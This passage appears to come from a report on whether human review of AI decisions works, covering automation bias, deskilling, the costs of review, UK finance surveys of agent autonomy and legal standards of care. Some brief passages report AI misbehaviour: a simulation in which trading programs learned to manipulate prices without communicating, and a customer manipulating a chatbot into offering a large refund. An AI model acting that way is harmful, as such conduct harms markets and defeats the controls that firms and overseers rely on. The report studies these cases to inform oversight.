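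There is less evidence on people who review AI-generated text or code in their ordinary work. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) analysed journals in which 145 first-year software engineering students recorded 962 exchanges with generative AI. The students reported intervening 172 times. About 74% of these interventions involved output that didn't suit the task, and only 17% involved incorrect output. The journals can't show how many errors the students missed, and experienced engineers would presumably catch more. But the results suggest that counting edits as evidence of careful review is risky for companies, since a reviewer can change a lot of a draft without checking its facts.

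People's own accounts of their checking are also weak evidence. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 American adults. Many said they checked AI output, for example by comparing it with other online sources, but a survey can't show how often they did this or how many mistakes they found.

### Why do reviewers miss errors?

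Automation bias explains much of this. Once people have seen a plausible answer, they have less reason to work out their own. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. Generative AI may make this worse because its text is usually fluent even when it is wrong, and people tend to believe text that is easy to read, according to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026). That is plausible, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had tested it directly.

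Companies often hope that AI explanations will help reviewers. In the 2024 meta-analysis, explanations made no significant difference. In the 2026 update, people gained more from AI when it explained its answers, but the researchers call that analysis exploratory. People can also gain on average while still accepting the AI's wrong answers.

Reviewers also miss errors because errors are rare. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to search images for particular objects, a task similar to screening luggage. Participants missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. An employee who reviews 50 cases a day from a system with a 1% error rate will see an error about once every two days. Halving the error rate may make the reviewer less likely to catch the errors that remain.

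Time pressure can make a careful check impossible, as it must have been for the Cigna doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each denial. AI adds to the pressure by producing more work to review. An employee who has seven hours a day for reviews and needs 15 minutes for each can review 28 cases. If AI helps the rest of the team produce 280 cases a day, the employee has 90 seconds for each. *Flow-by-Flow* argues that review becomes nominal when the volume stays above what reviewers can handle. The company can hire more reviewers, but that uses up some of the savings that led it to adopt AI.

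People who rely on AI may also lose the skills they need to check it. The best-known evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics. In late 2021 the clinics began using AI to spot polyps during colonoscopies, on some days but not others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

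The study was not a randomised comparison of doctors with and without experience of AI, so something else may have caused the fall. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the patients in the two periods differed and that the researchers didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which affects how much they find. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

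The doctors had almost 28 years' experience on average, so they are unlikely to have forgotten in three months how to find polyps. If the AI did cause the fall, it may have made them less attentive. Zhou mentions an earlier experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less around the screen when they used AI.

Later research is more reassuring. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after a period of using AI. The doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 29.7% of examinations before using AI and 30.0% after the researchers took it away. A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), found no decline in detection over three years in examinations done without AI at one hospital.

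The Norwegian trial is the more direct test of lost skill because it measured the same doctors after they stopped using AI. With only 13 doctors, it could have missed a modest decline. Lost skill is therefore a reasonable concern for companies, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for automation bias. None of these studies covered employees who spend years approving an AI's decisions and rarely make their own. Their skills may be at greater risk.

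### Can human review make a flawed system seem safe?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He argues that people generally can't do what the policies expect of them, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong and overruling it. Even so, he argues, the policies make it easier for governments to adopt flawed or controversial algorithms, because the promise of oversight reassures the public. If the algorithm then harms someone, the agency and its supplier can blame the employee who was supposed to stop it.

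Green would require agencies to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision and that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review and approve the agency's case. A private company doesn't need democratic approval to automate its invoices, but it should have the same evidence. A bank that justifies a risky credit model by saying that loan officers check its output should know how many of the model's errors they catch.

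The main difficulty with Green's argument is that an imperfect system with imperfect oversight may still be better than what it replaces. In both meta-analyses, people with AI did better than people without it. If a public agency's staff make more mistakes without an algorithm than with one, rejecting it because oversight is weak would harm the public. But average accuracy isn't the only consideration, because software can repeat the same mistake for everyone in the same situation, whereas different employees tend to make different mistakes.

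Defenders of human review can also reply that accuracy isn't its only purpose. Reviewers may know something that isn't in the data, as the suppliers' staff did in the lending experiment where extra discretion reduced late payments. They can also listen to someone who disputes a decision, consider new evidence and give reasons. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that their conclusion covers only the kinds of performance that researchers chose to measure.

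These benefits depend on the reviewer having time and information, and they don't all require a person to approve every case. A company can hear appeals after an automated decision, when the customer has had a chance to say what the software got wrong. A reviewer who only followed a score can't give real reasons for the decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a test of real oversight, which is whether responsibility leads back to a person who understood the system's behaviour and could influence it. The strongest argument for human approval before a decision takes effect is that the software may lack information, but this applies mainly to cases where the reviewer is likely to have some of it.

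### When is review worth the money?

A company can estimate whether reviewing a case is worthwhile by comparing the errors that reviewers catch with the errors they introduce and the cost of their time:

Net gain per reviewed case = *p·d·L* − (1 − *p*)·*f·M* − *c*

The values in the table are illustrative.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Share of the AI's outputs that are wrong | 1% or 2% |
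| *d* | Share of those errors that reviewers catch and correct | 50% |
| *L* | Loss from each uncorrected error | $4,000 |
| *f* | Share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly change | 1% |
| *M* | Cost of each wrong change | $1,000 |
| *c* | Cost of reviewing one case | $20 |

If the AI is wrong in 2% of cases, catching errors saves an average of $40 per case. The reviewer's wrong changes cost $9.80 and their time costs $20, so the company gains $10.20 per case. If the AI is wrong in 1% of cases, catching errors saves only $20, which covers the reviewer's time but not the wrong changes, and the company loses $9.90 per case.

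| Per 10,000 cases | AI wrong in 2% | AI wrong in 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 100 | 50 |
| Correct outputs wrongly changed | 98 | 99 |
| Saved by catching errors | $400,000 | $200,000 |
| Cost of wrong changes | $98,000 | $99,000 |
| Cost of reviewers' time | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Net result | $102,000 gain | $99,000 loss |

With the more accurate AI, the reviewers introduce about twice as many errors as they remove. With the less accurate AI, they barely change accuracy, but they are still worth paying because the errors they catch cost the company more than the ones they introduce.

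The break-even error rate is the value of *p* at which the net gain is zero. Rearranging the formula gives *p* = (*c* + *f·M*) / (*d·L* + *f·M*), or 30/2,010, which is about 1.5%. Changing a single assumption can change this rate considerably.

| Assumption | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|
| Original values | 1.5% |
| Reviewers catch 20% of errors, about as many as the inexperienced radiologists | 3.7% |
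| Reviewers catch 80% of errors | 0.9% |
| Each review costs $5 | 0.75% |
| Each uncorrected error costs $400 | 14% |
| Each uncorrected error costs $40,000 | 0.15% |

The size of the loss matters most, which supports the common practice of keeping people in decisions where a mistake would be very expensive. A company that assumes its reviewers catch 80% of errors when they catch 20% could keep paying for a review that loses money. A quicker review helps only if it stays useful. An employee who approves everything without looking has *d* and *f* equal to zero, so the company loses whatever it pays for the employee's time.

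The formula can give the wrong answer if *L* includes only the company's own losses. If an insurer wrongly refuses to pay a $4,000 hospital bill and the patient doesn't appeal, the insurer saves money and the patient loses $4,000. Review would look like a waste to the insurer even if it were very valuable to its customers, which is one reason to require review by law. A company that is still testing its system should also count the value of what it learns from the reviews, which could justify reviewing cases at a loss for a while.

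### How can companies improve the review?

One remedy is to make reviewers record their own judgment before they see the AI's. The AI then can't influence their first answer, and they can recheck the cases where the two disagree. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that made people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, including one that asked for their own decision first. These designs reduced overreliance more than showing explanations did, but people liked them less. Deciding first also removes much of the time saving, because the employee has to do the whole task. Companies are therefore more likely to find it worthwhile for serious decisions, or for a sample of routine ones.

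Planted errors can show whether reviewers are paying attention. Airport security systems insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags and record whether the screener notices. A company could do the same with wrong invoices or claims if it removes them before they take effect. If reviewers catch 30 of 60 planted errors, the company can estimate that *d* is 50%, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The tests also make errors more common, which may help reviewers stay alert. But planted errors need to resemble the system's real ones, since obvious mistakes would make reviewers look better than they are.

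Caseload limits reduce time pressure directly, and the formula can help set them. Suppose the company in the example, whose AI has an error rate of 2%, doubles the time for each review, raising the cost per review to $40. The extra time is worth the added cost only if reviewers then catch more than 75% of errors instead of 50%. The company could test this by giving some reviewers more time and comparing how many planted errors each group catches. Extra time won't help much if the reviewer lacks access to the customer's file, or if a manager questions every override. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* similarly treats oversight as a matter of how the organisation works first and screen design second.

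Warnings about doubtful outputs seem promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 preprint, 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases. They could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained serious planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, plus a score and a red, amber or green signal for each recommendation. These signals were based on ratings from three other AI models.

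Doctors with the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher, though the effect could plausibly be from about 1 to 14 points. Half the recommendations were wrong, far more than most companies would accept, so the signals may help less when errors are rare. Reviewers might also stop checking anything marked green, which would be a new kind of automation bias.

The same signals could help a company choose which cases to review. Suppose it has 100,000 cases a year, the AI is wrong in 1% of them, and the other values match the original example. Reviewing every case would lose the company $990,000 a year. If it can identify 10,000 cases that contain 600 of the 1,000 errors, reviewing only those would gain about $906,000. Reviewing the other 90,000 would lose about $1.9 million, because the AI is wrong in fewer than one in 200 of them.

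Selective review works only if the AI's errors are concentrated in the cases the company selects, so the other cases still need random checks. Those that people don't review may also count as solely automated decisions. The 2026 meta-analysis found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but other features of those experiments may explain the difference. In the 2024 version, only three experiments had divided the work in advance, and their average gain was small enough to be due to chance.

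## Is a human final decision becoming standard practice?

The most detailed recent evidence is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey published with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) on October 26. Of the 105 firms that completed it in full, 80% had deployed AI agents, but only 2% had given any of them broad autonomy, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Most of the agents support decisions that people make and carry out.

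A human final decision therefore looks standard in British finance, but "standard" can mean what most firms do, what supervisors and professional bodies expect, or what a court would regard as reasonable care. Many firms may follow a practice that no supervisor requires, and a court can find a common practice careless.

### What British financial firms do

Firms in the survey could report deploying more than one kind of agent, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

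| What the agents do | Share of firms | Approximate number of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Support a decision | 80% | 84 |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% | 48 |
| Act with conditional autonomy, so that a person must approve certain actions | 22% | 23 |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% | 2 |

The 2% figure probably understates how often software acts without a person's approval, because nearly half the firms already had agents that act within rules. For example, a bank might let an agent freeze a customer's card after a set pattern of suspicious payments. That agent wouldn't have broad autonomy, but it would freeze the card before anyone had looked at the case.

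Firms are more cautious about decisions that move money or settle a customer's case. No more than 9% used agents to execute trades, start payments or approve customer outcomes, or planned to within a year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide trades on its own, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news article that draws on the Financial Times. Automated messages to customers are spreading faster. About 16% of firms used agents for these, or 34% including planned deployments. A wrong message can also cost a company money, as Air Canada found.

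These figures cover only agents, so a lender whose older scoring model automatically refuses car loans could truthfully report having no autonomous agents.

Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out that the results describe the firms that took part rather than the whole sector. Percentages of firms also give a small building society the same weight as a global bank. Ten respondents accounted for 43% of the AI systems in the survey and 62% of those that firms considered most important, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). If one of the two firms with broadly autonomous agents is among those ten, the practice matters much more than the 2% figure suggests.

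The previous survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), also produced a figure of 2%, but that was the share of AI uses, not firms, that involved fully autonomous decisions. If 100 firms had 20 AI systems each, and 40 of the 2,000 systems were fully autonomous, those 40 could belong to as few as two firms (2%) or as many as 40 (40%).

The 2024 figure also covered every type of AI, including the statistical models that lenders use to score applicants, and came from a different sample of 118 firms, so the two surveys can't show whether autonomy has increased. The 2024 survey does show that automation was already common, since 55% of uses involved some automated decision-making.

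Neither survey shows how many firms have a person approve every output. Lewis Silkin reports that human approval was a common control in 2026, but mentions it alongside reviews before launch and checks on suppliers. In some firms, human approval may mean that a manager approved the system once. Naming someone accountable for AI is more clearly standard practice. In 2024, 84% of the firms using AI had a person accountable for their AI framework. However, most firms named at least three people or bodies as accountable, which could make it easier for each to blame the others, as Nissenbaum warned.

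### Why surveys disagree about autonomy

In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, reported that 62% of financial firms had deployed AI agents and that 93% of those firms gave the agents autonomy, according to the trade publication CIO Dive. That is about 58% of all the firms, compared with 2% in the British survey.

Different samples may explain some of this gap, but different definitions of autonomy can explain most of it. The British results alone can produce almost any figure, depending on which agents count as autonomous.

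| Agents that count as autonomous | Share of all 105 firms | Share of firms with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Only those with broad autonomy | 2% | About 3% |
| Also those that need approval for certain actions | 22–24% | 28–30% |
| Also those that act within predefined rules | 46–70% | 58–88% |
| All agents | 80% | 100% |

The ranges are necessary because the published figures don't show how many firms reported more than one kind. Under the third definition, as many as 88% of British firms with agents would give them autonomy, which is close to the Alliance's 93%, so the two surveys could describe similar behaviour. An agent that files invoices without asking for approval is autonomous in one sense, but this is little evidence of whether a bank would let it refuse a mortgage.

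The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that about 52% of financial firms were at least testing agentic AI, and 23% used it more widely. The report makes autonomy part of its definition of agentic AI, which covers systems that pursue a goal through a series of steps, choosing tools and changing their approach as they go. These figures don't show how often a human makes the final decision, because they would include both banks whose agents do research and then wait for an employee to decide and banks whose agents act without approval.

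The Cambridge survey covered 352 financial firms, a fairly high share of them small, from October 2025 to January 2026. Participation was voluntary, so firms interested in AI were probably more likely to answer. Its findings on attitudes are more useful here. About 55% of firms considered the loss of human oversight a leading risk, compared with 42% of regulators. Firms that keep people involved may therefore be acting on their own concerns as well as regulators'.

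Most regulators lack the data to know what is normal in their countries. Only 24% of the authorities that answered the question collected data on how widely firms used AI, and 43% had no plans to start within two years. The Cambridge report adds that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, has urged authorities to fill such gaps.

### Outside finance

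Fewer surveys of other industries cover review directly. In McKinsey's *The State of AI* (March 2025), 27% of companies that used generative AI said employees checked all of its output before use, and a similar share said they checked a fifth or less. McKinsey collected the answers in July 2024, so reviewing everything was already a minority practice before agents were common.

The November 2025 edition found that 65% of the companies with the largest gains from AI had a defined process for deciding when a person must validate its outputs, compared with 23% of other companies. This doesn't show that the process caused the gains, since well-run companies may be more likely to have both. Such a process may also exempt most outputs from review.

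Companies also limit how long an agent can work before someone checks on it. In the study by Pan and colleagues across many industries, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene.

Programmers often stop approving each step once they know a tool. Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code, the coding agent Anthropic sells, let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. This pattern may not carry over to decisions about loans or medical care, because programmers can test code and undo most changes.

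AI developers leave some decisions to people, both in their products and within their own companies. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it said the agent would ask for permission before taking consequential actions, such as making a purchase, and would refuse some risky tasks, such as bank transfers. In their 2025 safety policies, OpenAI and Anthropic left the decision to release a potentially dangerous model to senior leaders, who don't approve the model's individual outputs.

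### What bankers expect by 2031

*Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (Gibson, 2026) describes a survey of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries by the research firm FT Longitude, the software company SAS and Microsoft. About 76% expected banks to let AI make risk and credit decisions autonomously at scale by 2031.

This is consistent with the British finding that no more than 9% of firms expected agents to approve customer outcomes. Those firms were predicting only what agents would do within a year, while the bankers were predicting autonomous decisions in general about five years ahead. Credit decisions also include small consumer loans, which many lenders have automated for years. A banker could expect software to decide every credit card application in 2031 while a committee decides every large corporate loan.

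SAS and Microsoft sell AI to banks, so they benefit if bankers think everyone else is about to automate. The results also make banks look unprepared, which helps companies that sell tools for controlling AI. Only 18% of the banks had fully working governance processes for AI, 42% had no defined "kill switch" for turning off a model that exceeded its limits, and 92% had at least one language model that had operated or been developed outside the formal rules.

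Another result suggests that many bankers would give up some human control for better performance. About 63% would use a model whose decisions they couldn't explain if it performed better than one whose decisions they could explain. An employee could still approve each decision, but would have little basis for disagreeing with the model. American lenders would also struggle to give refused applicants the specific reasons that Regulation B requires.

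Forecasts of AI adoption can be too low as well as too high. In late 2025 the research firm Gartner predicted that 40% of financial firms would use AI agents by the end of 2026, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). The British survey and the Cloud Security Alliance both found higher shares before then, although the definitions and samples may differ.

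### What supervisors ask for

British financial supervisors put more emphasis on senior managers' accountability for AI systems, on testing and monitoring, and on limits to what the systems can do than on a person's approval of each case, which they don't treat as the normal control. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that firms had suggested a similar change.

The foreword to the FCA's *The Mills Review* describes firms moving from AI that recommends actions to AI that takes them. It argues that regulators shouldn't rush to write rules in response, and should instead keep to the FCA's existing approach of judging firms by the outcomes for their customers. Under that approach, a bank that wrongly refuses thousands of customers is judged on those refusals whether or not an employee approved each one.

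The FCA gave more detail on October 19, 2026, when it published examples of good and poor practice. According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, the regulator proposed no new rules but expected "meaningful human oversight" rather than a box-ticking exercise. Some firms had deployed AI before deciding who was responsible for it, and their staff had no clear way to report problems or challenge a decision.

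Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) adds that the FCA holds firms responsible for outcomes even when another company supplied the AI. The FCA's chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, told Reuters in December 2025 that it would also use the senior managers regime to hold bosses responsible for wrongdoing involving AI agents. Under that regime, the FCA can penalise a senior manager if the firm breaks a rule in the manager's area and the manager didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it. A manager could meet this standard by insisting on good tests and acting on the results, without seeing any individual case.

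Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, compared AI agents with human ones in a November 2026 speech. Economists call the difficulty of delegating work to someone whose aims differ from your own the "principal-agent problem". According to Legal 500, Hall argued that this kind of delegation was not new, and that firms needed governance, transparency and accountability rather than new regulations. Banks already manage human traders this way, by limiting how much each trader can risk and checking the results rather than approving every trade.

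Some limits work without human involvement at the time. In June 2026, members of the AI consortium discussed "execution boundaries", which separate a language model's output from the software that acts on it, according to minutes from the Bank of England. Suppose a customer gets a chatbot to offer a £5,000 refund. The chatbot sends the request to a simple program that can pay no more than £200, so it blocks the request. Nothing the customer or the chatbot writes can change the limit, because the limit is outside the language model.

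Members also proposed that firms handle failures by identifying the type of failure, deciding which signals would reveal it, collecting the minimum evidence needed to diagnose it, and containing the damage with controls prepared in advance. For the chatbot, the signal might be a sudden rise in refunds, the evidence a log of its conversations, and the control a switch that sends all refunds to staff. These are the members' views, not Bank or FCA policy, but they help explain why some of them thought a person in the loop wasn't practical everywhere.

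Financial regulators have experience with this approach because automated trading is too fast for people to approve each order. In August 2012, faulty software at the American firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $400 million. EU rules that took effect in 2018 require firms that trade automatically to set limits on the price and size of orders, monitor trading in real time, and be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once.

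Supervisors also worry about problems that no individual reviewer could see. The Financial Policy Committee has warned that agents at different institutions could respond to the same information and amplify market swings, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). If 50 funds' agents all recommend selling the same bond, each fund's manager may see a sensible sale and approve it. 凤凰网 describes a simulation by researchers at the Wharton School in which trading programs gradually came to manipulate prices without communicating. To detect this, a regulator or an exchange would have to compare trades across firms.

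Human involvement still matters to supervisors. At workshops run by the Bank for International Settlements, a body owned by central banks, supervisors and financial firms said there was little interest in using generative or agentic AI for high-stakes decisions. They wanted tools that explain AI to help people oversee it, not to replace those people, according to the Cambridge report.

The approach also depends on firms accepting responsibility, and many would rather share it. In the Cambridge survey, 38% of regulators thought the regulated firm should bear primary responsibility when AI causes harm, but only 18% of financial firms agreed. Firms most often said that it should depend on the case (35%). If a supervisor gives up case-by-case approval because it expects the firm to answer for the results, the firm may later blame its supplier.

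Lawmakers have moved in the opposite direction for some decisions that can seriously harm an individual. California will require a person to corroborate a dismissal based mainly on software, and several American states bar health insurers from letting AI alone refuse care. These laws protect people who may have little power to challenge a decision. Financial supervisors deal with a much wider range of AI uses, many of which cause little harm if they go wrong.

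### The case for approving each decision

Approval has an advantage over monitoring when a company can't reverse a mistake. Monitoring can show that an agent sent money to a fraudster, but the company may not get the money back. Someone who must approve the payment has a chance to stop it.

Checking a random sample of an AI's outputs can find a common fault quickly and takes much less time than approving every output. Suppose a company's agent makes 2,000 supplier payments a day, and a faulty update sends 5% of them to the wrong account. An employee who checks 50 random payments a day and recognises any errors has about a 92% chance of finding the fault on the first day. At three minutes a payment, this takes two and a half hours, while approving all 2,000 would take 100 hours.

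Suppose the agent works normally but accepts one fake invoice for £2 million. The random sample has only a 2.5% chance of including that payment, and the check would come after the money had gone. If the company requires approval for payments above £50,000 and makes 20 of these a day, an employee can check them all in an hour. Supporters of case-by-case approval are therefore right about rare, expensive and irreversible actions, even though approving every payment would be wasteful. The company still needs the random checks, because an approver who sees only large payments would miss a fault in the small ones.

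The controls meant to replace approval are also often missing. In the 2026 British survey, 94% of firms had company-wide AI policies or standards, but about half reported ongoing monitoring. For AI bought from other companies, 24% relied on a deep technical understanding of the system, compared with 77% for systems they built themselves. For their most important bought systems, 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. If a firm without monitoring stopped approving outputs, it might have no other way to notice that a supplier's update had made the system worse.

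Hall's comparison with human agents has limits too. A trader who ignores a risk limit can lose a job, a bonus or a licence, and that prospect influences how the trader behaves. A company can switch off an AI agent, but the agent has no career to protect. The company therefore has to rely more on tests and fixed limits, and tests can miss situations nobody thought of.

Even if an AI system is accurate, a person about to lose a job or be refused medical care may reasonably want someone to consider their circumstances before the decision takes effect. An executive who answers for the whole system can't do this for thousands of people.

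These arguments are weaker when the reviewer can't do the job properly. A reviewer with 90 seconds for a complicated case gives little consideration to the person the decision affects and is likely to miss errors. The company may also delay building better controls because it believes the reviewer is already catching the errors. It has a better reason to keep the reviewer for now if it has measured how many errors the reviewer catches and doesn't yet have another control that works as well.

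### What a court would expect

Following a common practice is evidence of reasonable care, but courts don't have to accept it as enough. The best-known American example is *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about two tugboats that lost their barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios, so their captains missed the weather warnings. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held that an entire industry could be too slow to adopt a useful precaution.

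English courts give more weight to professional opinion, as in the Bolam test for doctors. But in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords held that the medical opinion supporting a doctor must have a logical basis. A hospital could therefore show that other hospitals also have a doctor approve every AI diagnosis and still lose the case if the doctors had no time to look at the scans.

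The same reasoning could help a company that doesn't have a person approve each case. If it tested its system thoroughly, limited what the system could do and monitored the results, it could argue that it took more care than a competitor whose employees approved every output without reading it. That argument would be harder to make if the law specifically required a person, or if the company had promised customers a human decision, as UnitedHealth allegedly did.

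In 1947 Judge Learned Hand proposed that a defendant is careless if they skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Courts don't usually calculate this exactly. The test closely resembles the earlier formula for deciding whether review is worth the money. In that example, review was worth its cost when the AI was wrong in 2% of cases, so a company that skipped it could look careless. When the AI was wrong in only 1% of cases, review cost more than it saved, so skipping it would be easier to defend.

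Under Hand's test, a court counts harm to other people as well as to the company, so it could include patients' losses that an insurer left out of its own calculation.
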